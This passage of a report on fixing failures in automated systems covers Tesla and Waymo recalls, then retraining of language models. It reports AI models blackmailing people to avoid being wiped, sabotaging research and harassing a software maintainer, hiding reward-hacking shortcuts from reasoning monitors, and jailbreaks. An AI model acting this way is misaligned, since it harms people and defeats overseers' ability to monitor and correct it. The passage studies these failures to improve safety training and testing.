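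There is still a good case for warnings. In more than half of the frontal crashes with usable data, the driver had at least five seconds to see the hazard, which is long enough for an alerted driver to brake. NHTSA's comparison with other manufacturers also suggests that stronger checks on drivers are practical, though it does not prove that they reduce crashes, because the agency decided against a simple comparison of crash rates between companies. The software also reached nine in ten of the two million cars within months, and few other changes could have reached so many cars that quickly.

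Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University who studies automated vehicles, doubts that any monitoring can keep drivers attentive. She told Krisher that once a system takes over the steering, the driver's brain has little left to do, and a driver can face the road with open eyes and still be "a million miles away". If so, even a perfect camera would miss some inattentive drivers, because it can track where they look but not what they are thinking about. This limit is serious, but it applies less to drivers who are looking at a phone, whom a camera can detect. In the same article, Koopman complained that Tesla had tried "the least possible remedy" to see what NHTSA would accept.

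Tesla maintains that responsibility lies with the driver and that drivers benefit from deciding when to use Autopilot. In a statement reproduced in EV inFocus' *Timetable for more affordable Tesla slips further*, it cited one crash for every 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in late 2022, against one for every 1.4 million miles without it. But drivers tend to use Autopilot on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile anyway. Tesla's published rates also typically count only crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and NHTSA notes that airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record. Even if the comparison were fair, it would show that Autopilot is safer than driving without it, not that the recall made Autopilot safer. Tesla also said that Autopilot brings benefits "when used properly", but the recall was about improper use.

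Advertising can weaken a driver warning. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA listed 15 public statements about FSD and asked Tesla whether they were accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, its chief executive, Elon Musk, answered a user's question about texting while driving with "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". A driver who has read such statements may reasonably treat an alert as a formality. A California judge ruled in December 2025 that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively, according to a news report cited in a letter from Senator Markey's office.

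Warnings can reduce misuse but are unlikely to eliminate it, and they help most when the car can reliably detect that the driver has stopped watching the road. Tesla has published no evidence that its recall improved this ability. The car can limit one kind of misuse without monitoring the driver's attention. If Autosteer is meant for controlled-access highways, the software can check which road the car is on and keep Autosteer from starting anywhere else.

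## Restricting where and when a system operates

Keeping Autosteer off ordinary roads would be an operating limit. Engineers can impose such a limit before they know the cause of a failure, as they can with a filter, but it works only if dangerous conditions are recognised early enough to keep the car away. For example, a rule against driving on flooded roads fails when the operator doesn't know that a road is flooded.

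### Recognising the conditions

An operator can learn about a dangerous condition in several ways, and they differ mainly in how much warning they give.

| Source of the warning | Example of a rule | When the warning comes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The type of road on the map | No driving on freeways | Always known | The map is wrong, which is rare for freeways |
| A list of planned events | No using ramps that will close tonight | Hours or days ahead | A crew closes a lane that nobody listed |
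| A forecast or official alert | No driving on fast roads during flood warnings | Usually hours ahead | A drain overflows before anyone issues a warning |
| The car's own sensors | Stop at deep water | Seconds ahead | The car misses the water, or detects it and drives on |

A correct warning can still come too late. Suppose an operator needs 40 minutes to clear its cars from the streets, because some are carrying passengers, and an alert comes 25 minutes before one of them floods. Some cars will still be on the road for the first 15 minutes of the flood.

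### Waymo's flood recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo's description of the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) closely matches this event: on higher-speed roads, a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects such water, and could then lose control.

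The car's sensors worked, but the car responded wrongly to what they detected. Waymo left the field for the cause blank. One possible explanation is that stopping in a fast lane is also dangerous, and most water on a road is shallow enough to cross. Software that has to balance the risk of a flood against the risk of a rear-end crash might slow the car without stopping it, which is a bad compromise if the water is deep.

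Waymo restricted its whole driverless fleet of 3,791 cars the same day. It used weather limits and map changes to keep them away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later it decided on a recall and called these limits an interim remedy. NHTSA told Waymo in a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), to file an amended report because the company had not yet described the final remedy.

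The limits made Waymo depend on forecasts and maps to avoid floods, even though the car on 20 April had recognised the water without either. This was reasonable while the car's response to water was unsafe. But the interim remedy would not make a car stop if it reached deep water despite the limits.

On 20 May a Waymo car got stranded on a flooded street in Atlanta. Waymo said the flooding came before any official alert. If so, a restriction that takes effect only after an alert could not have prevented the stranding. Floods that come before an alert may also be more dangerous than average, since other drivers and road crews have had no warning either.

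Waymo also paused service in five cities over the risk of flooding, a much wider limit than avoiding certain fast roads. In San Antonio, it changed the cars' software before resuming service in September. It is unclear whether those changes were the final remedy NHTSA had asked for.

An operator can catch more floods by acting on weaker warnings, but the number of unnecessary restrictions rises steeply. Suppose somewhere in a city a fast road is under water for 30 hours a year, and cars are equally likely to drive into the water in any of those hours.

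| Rule | Hours off the road per year | Flooded hours avoided | Coverage | Hours lost without a flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for official flood warnings | 200 | 24 | 80% | 176 |
| Stop whenever heavy rain is possible | 500 | 29 | 97% | 471 |

The stricter rule avoids five more flooded hours than the looser one, but it also blocks 295 more hours of harmless driving, or 59 for each additional flooded hour avoided. The looser rule blocks about seven harmless hours for each flooded hour it avoids. No weather rule would avoid the last flooded hour, when a water main bursts on a dry day.

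Some roads flood repeatedly because they lie low or drain badly. An operator can solve this part of the problem more simply by permanently removing those roads from the map. Cars then have to detour around them even on dry days, but nobody has to predict the rain. Waymo's map changes may have included roads of this kind, though its report doesn't list them.

### Stopping short of the water in San Francisco

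A storm flooded several parts of San Francisco on 18 November 2026. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*, an entry in The Machine Record's incident register. The company paused service at around 11 in the morning. By then, several of its cars had caused traffic jams because they could not navigate flooded streets, Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

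The Waymo car described in most detail stopped in front of the water instead of driving into it. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that two lanes of Oak Street had flooded, with water spouting out of manhole covers, and that the stopped car blocked one of the few lanes other drivers could still use. The Machine Record lists another car as "disabled" at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street, which could mean that it drove into water and broke down, or that it stopped and could not continue. Waymo's logs would show which happened.

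The difference matters because the recall concerns cars that fail to stop. Entering deep water endangers the people in the car. Stopping in front of it avoids that danger, but the car may delay an ambulance or be hit by another vehicle. If Waymo's software has changed so that cars now stop where they used to drive on, the new failure is much less serious than the old one. Counting both as "flood incidents" would hide the improvement.

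However, the Oak Street car is weak evidence that Waymo has corrected the defect, because the recall covers higher-speed roads and Oak Street is a city street. Waymo's cars may always have stopped for water at city speeds, where stopping is less dangerous.

Waymo acted earlier for the next storm, pausing service in San Francisco on 23 November ahead of heavy rain and king tides, the highest tides of the year (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the pause started at 4 a.m., covered the whole city and had no end date. Tides are predictable years ahead and rain a few days ahead. Forecasts can't identify which manhole will overflow, but Waymo doesn't need to know that if it pauses the whole city.

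### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo set its other interim limit of 2026 because its cars had been driving into freeway construction zones. It did not need a forecast to apply this limit, since the cars' maps mark every freeway.

The first cases were in Phoenix, where six cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area later drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars did not recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Keeping the cars off freeways prevents them from entering closed freeway lanes in either case.

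| Dates in 2026 | Freeway driving | Entries that Waymo listed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 19 April | Allowed | 6, in Phoenix |
| After 20 April | Restricted, probably not in California | None |
| 18 May | Allowed in the Bay Area | 7, in the Bay Area |
| 19 May to 24 June | Restricted | None |
| 25 June to 30 September | Allowed again, with new software | None |
| 1 October to 6 November | Allowed | 8 |
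| 9 November | Allowed | 3, in the Bay Area |
| From 11 November | Banned in California, then halted by Waymo across the US | None |

Waymo lifted the April limit after improving how it learned of freeway closures and responded to them. The seven entries in May do not necessarily show that those improvements failed, because the limit may not have covered the Bay Area. Waymo does not say where it applied, but Potter counts the November halt as only the second in California in 2026 in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The May halt was presumably the first, so the Bay Area cars had probably stayed on freeways throughout the April limit. If so, the mistake was to restrict one region while the same driving system kept using freeways in another.

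The June recall covered 3,871 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system. Waymo began sending out new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, weigh them more heavily against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also found new ways to identify planned closures and let its remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered one.

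Three months later the entries started again, so the software had not ended the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. That is 11 entries in 40 days, compared with 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. Comparing the two counts isn't a fair test of the software, because Waymo's fleet had grown and some of its cars were off the freeways for part of the spring. Waymo also mentions "other events" in the spring without describing them.

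*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo made another change on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". The wording suggests the change was meant to keep cars away from known closures, which would depend on Waymo knowing about each one. Three days after the change, three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame.

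The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. A ban on freeways would have prevented this, but a list of planned roadworks would not, because it didn't happen in a construction zone. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from freeways starting 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets too.

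Waymo filed a new recall, 26E086, on 19 November, covering 4,488 cars with fifth- or sixth-generation systems. It is separate from the smaller June recall, which left out the sixth generation. Nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane events, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). At the end of November Waymo was still working on the final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim one. California's ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

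### What the two limits cost

The freeway limit affects only the places where Waymo had allowed freeway driving. These were five of its 13 operating areas (other outlets count 15 cities): the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Passengers there can still ride on surface streets, but long trips take longer and some may no longer be worth taking. The spring limit lasted about five weeks.

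Nearly all of the freeway driving that Waymo gave up was harmless. If one freeway trip in 20,000 would have entered a closed lane, the limit cancels or diverts 19,999 other trips to prevent that one entry. Diverted trips carry their own risks because surface streets have more junctions, pedestrians and stopped school buses, and Waymo's cars had kept passing stopped school buses after an earlier recall. Waymo should check whether incidents on those streets rise while the freeway limit is in force.

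The April flood limit disrupted service much less than the city-wide pauses did while they lasted, because it affected only certain fast roads at certain times. During a city-wide pause, a passenger could not get a Waymo at all, even on high, dry ground, though a weather pause can end when the storm does. Waymo gave no figures for lost rides in its reports on the flood recall and the June freeway recall, so the total disruption can't be compared.

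The freeway limit contained the problem better than the flood limits did. Its coverage was nearly complete while in force, and it didn't require anyone to predict where the next closure would be. Outsiders can also check it, because anyone who sees an empty Waymo on a California freeway knows something is wrong. Waymo did not publish the rainfall or alert level that triggers its flood limits, so someone who sees a car driving through heavy rain can't tell whether it should be there.

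The freeway limit is costly, so Waymo has a strong reason to lift it. Once it does, protection depends entirely on the new software, which was not enough in October. Waymo can keep the flood limit in place for years at a tolerable cost, but when a flood arrives without a warning, the cars still have to rely on whatever software they have that day.

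## Retraining a model on the cases it failed

Keeping cars off freeways doesn't change the driving software. The most direct way to change behaviour that a model learned from data is to train the model further on the cases it got wrong. Retraining can still be as narrow as a blocklist, and the narrowness is harder to spot because reading a model's parameters, unlike reading a blocklist, doesn't show which cases the new training changed.

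### From an incident to training data

Take the chatbot that gave a parent an adult dose of paracetamol for a toddler. Its developer has one bad conversation, which is too little to train on, and would typically proceed like this:

1. Write hundreds or thousands of variants of the parent's question, usually with another language model's help.
2. Write a good answer to each one, or have a model draft several and throw away the bad ones.
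3. Add harmless questions that resemble the dangerous ones, such as whether a toddler can take paracetamol with milk, and give them ordinary helpful answers.
4. Train the model on all of this, mixed with general material so that it keeps its other abilities.

The third step guards against overblocking. If every training example with a question about a toddler ends in a refusal, the model may learn to refuse whenever someone mentions a toddler.

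Developers commonly do the training in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make the good answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader (often another model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to write good answers, but it teaches whatever the grader rewards, which may differ from what the developer wanted.

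### What the model may learn

Retraining can have three outcomes. The model may learn only the listed cases, so that it answers questions about paracetamol correctly but still gets ibuprofen wrong. It may learn the whole class and stop giving unsafe doses of any drug. Or it may learn to remove the sign of the failure that the grader checks for, without correcting the failure itself. For example, if the grader marks an answer as unsafe when it cites a web page about adult doses, the model can earn full marks by giving the same dose without the citation.

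The figures below are invented to show how the three results would look to a developer whose chatbot answered half of the test questions unsafely before training.

| Unsafe answers found after training | Learned the listed cases | Learned the class | Learned to hide the symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained questions, checked by the grader | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| New questions, checked by the grader | 43% | 6% | 4% |
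| New questions, checked by a pharmacist | 43% | 6% | 47% |

A developer who looks only at the first row can't tell the results apart. Developers keep some variants out of training so that they can use new questions to identify the model that learned only the listed cases. This test doesn't catch the model that hides the symptom, which looks like the best of the three until somebody checks the doses without relying on the grader.

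The training examples don't determine which result the developer gets, because many different lessons fit them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with what they call model spec midtraining. Before the usual fine-tuning, they trained models on synthetic documents that discuss a "Model Spec", a developer's description of how its model should behave. Two models could then have different values after identical fine-tuning, depending on which Model Spec their documents had discussed.

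Researchers have also begun to test directly whether a model has learned to please its grader. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI developed a method that uses synthetic documents to teach a model what its grader likes and what another authority, such as users or the law, likes. They apply it to copies of the model from different points in its reinforcement learning and compare whose wishes each copy follows. If later copies follow the grader more, the training is producing a model that aims at the score. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find this shift toward the grader.

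### Image networks trained on one distortion

An early and clear case of narrow learning comes from image recognition. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2018) compared how well people and neural networks name the object in a distorted picture. Networks trained on ordinary pictures did much worse than people on noisy ones. The researchers then tried the obvious repair, training networks directly on distorted pictures.

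The networks beat people on the exact distortion they had trained on but did very poorly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did not make a network robust to uniform noise, which shifts every pixel's brightness by a random amount. The two look much alike to a person, who would call both "grainy". If the failure class is "misreads grainy pictures", the training fixed one variant but not a closely related one.

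The 2018 networks learned to sort pictures into 16 categories, while today's language models are trained on a large part of the internet before anyone fine-tunes them. A language model may already have a general concept of an unsafe dose or a threat, which a few examples can activate. The 2018 networks had no comparable concept of noise. The experiment is therefore a good reason to test for narrow learning, but it is weak evidence of how often such learning happens now.

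### Defences built from a few observed attacks

*Rapid Response: Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with a Few Examples* (Peng et al., 2024) studies a situation closer to an incident response. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. The researchers assumed that a developer has seen one example of each of several attack strategies and wants to quickly block other prompts that use the same strategies. They used a language model to generate many prompts similar to each example, then used these prompts in five defences.

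The strongest defence was a trained input filter. It cut the success rate of the observed kinds of attack by a factor of more than 240, and of other attacks by a factor of more than 15. If 4,800 attacks in each group would have succeeded without the filter, at most 20 of the observed kinds would still succeed with it, compared with up to 320 of the others.

Both results are far better than those for image networks. The generated examples are probably part of the reason, since the filter learned from many versions of each attack, and Peng and colleagues found that the number and quality of these examples mattered a great deal. But the training changed only the filter, and the model behind it would still respond to any attack that got past. The researchers also chose the unseen attacks beforehand, while people who attack a real system can keep trying until they find something the filter misses.

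### Training Claude not to blackmail

The most detailed public account of a company trying to train away a failure comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In 2025 its researchers placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model handling a company's email learns that an employee who is about to wipe the model is having an affair. Models including Claude sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic calls such behaviour agentic misalignment because the model does the harm while acting as an agent, using tools and making its own decisions.

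*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes what Anthropic tried next. The main test averaged results from three honeypots, staged scenarios that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 gave in 22% of the time.

The researchers first trained the model on scenarios very similar to those in the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI refused the unethical option and fine-tuned the model on them. The failure rate fell only to 15%.

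The next version used the same kind of scenario with better answers. To generate them, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to respect established rules, then removed the instructions before training. The new answers more often explained why the unethical option was wrong, while the earlier ones tended to ignore that option. Training on the new answers reduced the failure rate to about 3%, and a dataset nearly three times as large reduced it to about 1%.

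The researchers then made a dataset less like the test, which they call "difficult advice". In it, a user faces the dilemma and asks Claude what to do. For example, the user might be able to achieve a reasonable goal by getting around an oversight procedure. Claude has no tools, no goal of its own and no opportunity to blackmail anyone. Claude wrote the answers and then rewrote each one to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

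| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens of text | Failures on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, AI explains its reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice did as well as the largest set of test-like scenarios with about one twenty-eighth of the text.

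#### The separate audits

The last two rows of the table look equally good on the honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit covering a much wider range of bad behaviour. Direct training on scenarios like the honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. The model trained on difficult advice did best in the audit's overall category for misaligned behaviour.

Released models showed the same pattern. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models differ in many other ways, including size.

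Direct training also has a drawback that a blocklist does not. The honeypots were useful because the developer could use them to detect problems in the model's general behaviour. Once the model has trained on near copies of them, a good score is weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. The developer can then no longer rely on the honeypots to measure the wider problem, and has fixed little of it. Kutasov and colleagues call such interventions "risky" for this reason. They still consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak, where the training cases make up most of the class.

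#### Documents, stories and unused tools

Anthropic also tried to change what the model expects of AIs in general. Its researchers thought the safety training might have rewarded the blackmail by accident, the blackmail might have spread from training on other skills, or the safety training might have left a gap. They now mostly believe the third explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training examples were ordinary chats without tools. In an unfamiliar situation with tools, the model seems to have relied on what it had learned from the internet, where stories about AIs facing shutdown often go badly.

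One piece of evidence for this is that, in a version of the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI another name than when it called the AI Claude. It still misbehaved under its own name, so the safety training had only partly attached to the Claude character.

The researchers therefore trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, none of them specifically about blackmail. A large, carefully made set of this material reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. That is a big improvement for material so unlike the test, but the model is still far from fixed, since it blackmails someone in nearly one in five staged cases.

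A smaller change added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to safety exercises that were otherwise ordinary chats. Scores on the honeypots improved somewhat faster during reinforcement learning, even though the tools were of no use for the task. This is roughly what one would expect if the original problem was that the model had only practised good behaviour in plain chats.

### Whether the effect lasts

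A fix made by retraining can disappear when the developer later trains the model for another purpose. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by putting four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on the constitutional documents, through further reinforcement learning. The improvement persisted, and those three versions still did better than the fourth.

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI got a different result after training a model on documents that depict misaligned AIs. The model behaved worse in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to vanish after the model was trained in reasoning. The effect also did not extend to more realistic tests of chats and agents, where a model that had read about well-behaved AIs scored about the same as one that had read about badly behaved ones. OpenAI describes these as early negative results for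 one model.

The two findings may not conflict. Anthropic's further training used exercises that target harmlessness, so it had the same aim as the documents. OpenAI's reasoning training had a different purpose and could have overwritten the documents' effect. The companies also used different documents, which can matter. When Anthropic's researchers added fictional stories to theirs, bad behaviour in the staged tests fell by a further factor of between 1.3 and 3. An experiment that gave both companies' documents to one model, followed by both kinds of further training, could show which of these differences matters.

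*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results from an attempt to automate the whole procedure. AI agents worked on one failure at a time, such as deception, flattery or compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried to raise its scores on several public benchmarks without damaging its general abilities. For all ten failures, the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in audits made up of long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each.

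The agents tried many methods, and some will have scored well by luck, so their scores on the benchmarks they optimised for are probably too high. The score on the benchmark they did not optimise for doesn't have this problem. Using several benchmarks may also be why the fixes generalised. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) used three for privacy violations, and a method that merely memorises the style of one test gains nothing on the other two. But researchers had already defined these failures well enough to build several benchmarks for them, and a developer who has only one screenshot of a failure is in a much worse position.

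Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less optimistic. Lindsey, who is on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update appeared in December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, and Lindsey can see far more of the company's training than it publishes. However, the update is a statement of research priorities and gives no failure rates to check this judgement against. An interpretability team also has some reason to stress the problems that other methods leave unsolved. Both accounts can be true if most attempts have only narrow effects and Kutasov and colleagues mainly describe the exceptions.

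### Google's penalty on written reasoning

In the cases so far, the training did too little. Google has described a case in which it made a problem harder to see.

Models that solve hard problems usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out what a model is doing. They look for reward hacking, among other things, where a model earns its score through a shortcut. A model that has to write a program might write one that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, which passes the tests but is useless for anything else.

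Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning in one small training run, which was not part of any released model. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Anyone monitoring the model by searching for such words would have concluded that the problem was more than half solved.

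Meanwhile, solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

These percentages have different bases. To compare them, suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and that this number rose by 26%, as the suspicious features did.

| | Start of training | End of training |
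|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

On this estimate, silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled while open ones fell by only about 10%. The 61% figure therefore overstates even the drop in open shortcuts. Perhaps the model still mentioned many of its shortcuts, but more briefly or in milder words.

#### Why the penalty suppressed the symptom

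Reinforcement learning favours whatever scores best, so the result depends on what the grader can penalise. Suppose a program earns 1 point if it passes the tests. An honest attempt passes 60% of the time, so it earns 0.6 on average, while a shortcut always passes. If the grader takes off 0.7 points whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut, a shortcut the model explains earns 0.3, and one it doesn't mention still earns 1. Training will therefore push the model towards taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

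Now suppose the grader ignores the reasoning, inspects the program itself and recognises a shortcut 80% of the time. Any shortcut then earns 0.44 on average, whatever the model writes about it, which is less than the honest attempt earns. The penalty is the same size as before, but it now applies to the shortcut itself rather than to signs of it in the reasoning, which the model could leave out without losing reward.

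Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise in suspicious solutions, since shortcuts can become more common in any run that rewards them.

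This was a single small run, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. Gemini models may also be unusual, since Cheng reports that they are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning. The size of the effect is more surprising than its direction. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write while reasoning.

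A developer can make the same mistake on purpose after an incident. If reporters publish a model's alarming reasoning, the quickest way to prevent a second story is to train the model not to write such things. Lindsey's update suggests models' written reasoning is becoming less informative even without such training. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on monitors that read a model's internal activity, which is harder to hide by penalizing what the model writes.

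### Why some training spread further

The best-supported difference between the successes and the failures is the quality of the answers in the training data. When the training scenarios resembled Anthropic's test, better answers lowered the failure rate from 15% to about 3%. Answer quality also mattered when the training data consisted of advice. When the researchers skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution, the failure rate was 19%, barely better than with no training, so using training data unlike the test did little by itself.

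Kutasov and colleagues think the better answers worked because they gave reasons. That is plausible, but the rewriting could also have changed other things, such as the decisions, the tone or the amount of detail. Isolating the effect of reasons would require two sets of answers that reach the same decisions, only one of which explains them.

Several results support broader fixes. In the audit, the advice did better than test-like scenarios, though it differed from them in its answers as well as its subject, so its advantage may not be due to breadth alone. Agents that worked on several benchmarks at once found fixes that carried over, and even unused tools in the safety exercises helped a little. The filter of Peng and colleagues was broad in a more limited way. It used many versions of each known attack, and it worked better against familiar attacks than unfamiliar ones.

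For reinforcement learning, much depends on whether the grader can detect the harm itself. The argument for this is stronger than the data, which in Google's case come from one run. Researchers at several organisations are trying to find better support for such arguments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure how much each training pressure makes a trait more or less common. A method like this might separate the effect of the penalty in Google's run from that of the reward for passing tests, which would show a developer which of the two to change.

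All the language-model results come from staged tests rather than ordinary use. A model may also learn to recognise staged situations. The Claude models in Anthropic's experiments were originally trained before the blackmail scenario was published, so they could not have read about it, but they might still have noticed that it was artificial.

Real cases are less clear-cut than the scenarios. Anthropic (2026) describes a volunteer software maintainer who rejected code from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to get the decision reversed. The agent had no secret to reveal and faced no shutdown, so thousands of examples about blackmail and deletion would not have included a case quite like this one. The harm was still much the same as in the blackmail scenarios, because an AI pressured a person who stood in its way.

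## Testing a fix on variants of the trigger

Anthropic discovered that its first training against blackmail was narrow by also testing the model on situations unlike those in the training. A developer can test any fix this way before release. Repeating the question from the publicized incident shows only that the fix works on that question.

### The procedure

Before releasing a fix, the developer should:

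1. Replay the trigger, several times if the system's behaviour varies from run to run.
2. Write variants that differ from the trigger but lead to the same harm, and confirm that the old version fails on them.
3. Keep some kinds of variant from the people who build the fix.
4. Add harmless cases that closely resemble the dangerous ones, to measure overblocking.
5. Rerun the tests from earlier releases and incidents, to catch regressions (faults that the new version causes or brings back).

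One clean replay is weak evidence that a fix to a language model worked. Suppose the chatbot told the toddler's parent to give an adult dose in one attempt out of five. Without any fix, it would still pass a single replay 80% of the time. It would take 14 clean replays in a row to bring the chance of an unfixed chatbot passing them all below 5%.

Variants can change the wording, the setting, what the system can sense, or the order of events.

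| What changes | Chatbot that gave an adult dose | Car that passed a stopped school bus |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or appearance | The parent misspells the medicine | The bus comes from another manufacturer |
| Setting | The parent writes in Spanish | The street has four lanes instead of two |
| What the system can sense | The parent sends a blurry photo of the label | Low sun shines behind the flashing lights |
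| Order of events | The parent mentions the child's age three messages before asking about the dose | Another driver passes the bus while the car waits |

The test has to use variants that the old version fails on, because otherwise the fix gets credit for cases that were never a problem. If the old chatbot already answered 20 of 50 variants safely, a patch that did nothing would score 40%.

Holding back whole kinds of variant is a stricter test than holding back a random selection. If the builders have seen 50 English questions about paracetamol, they will learn little from 50 more. Research on automated program repair, in which software writes fixes for faulty code, shows why builders should not see every test. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes* (2026) describes AI-written patches that pass all the developers' tests by using a narrow rule fitted to the observed failure. Such patches made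 up about 16% of the faulty repairs in the study. Older repair tools did worse. According to *ComPass* (2026), a 2015 study by Qi and colleagues found that most patches that passed the available tests were wrong.

Once the builders have changed the fix in response to the held-out results, those variants no longer count as held out, so the next version needs to be tested on new ones.

The harmless test cases should closely resemble the dangerous ones. The patch on "paracetamol" and "toddler" blocked 400 harmless questions in a million, so a random sample of 1,000 harmless questions would probably include none of them. A few dozen ordinary questions about toddlers and paracetamol would reveal the problem.

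### A worked example

Suppose the old chatbot gave an unsafe dose on all of 100 variants. Fifty are reworded English questions about paracetamol, like those the builders worked with. The other 50, which the builders never saw, are about other medicines or in other languages. The fix prevents unsafe answers to 48 of the first group and 18 of the second.

| Variants | Stopped | Rate | 95% interval |
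|---|---|---|---|
| Like the trigger | 48 of 50 | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Held out | 18 of 50 | 36% | 24% to 50% |
| All together | 66 of 100 | 66% | 56% to 75% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works well for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. If the fix stops a share *p* of *n* variants, and *z* is 1.96, the two limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

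The fix nearly always works on questions like the parent's and usually fails on the rest, but someone who saw only the pooled score of 66% might conclude that it works moderately well everywhere. The interval around that score contains neither group's rate. The score also depends on how many variants of each kind the tester wrote. With 90 familiar variants and 10 held-out ones, the same fix would score about 90%.

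The intervals account only for random variation in the choice of test variants. Fifty questions from one template resemble each other, so they carry less information than 50 independent ones, and the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals show. Even a perfect score doesn't rule out failures, since the interval for 50 out of 50 extends down to 93%.

### From test scores to coverage

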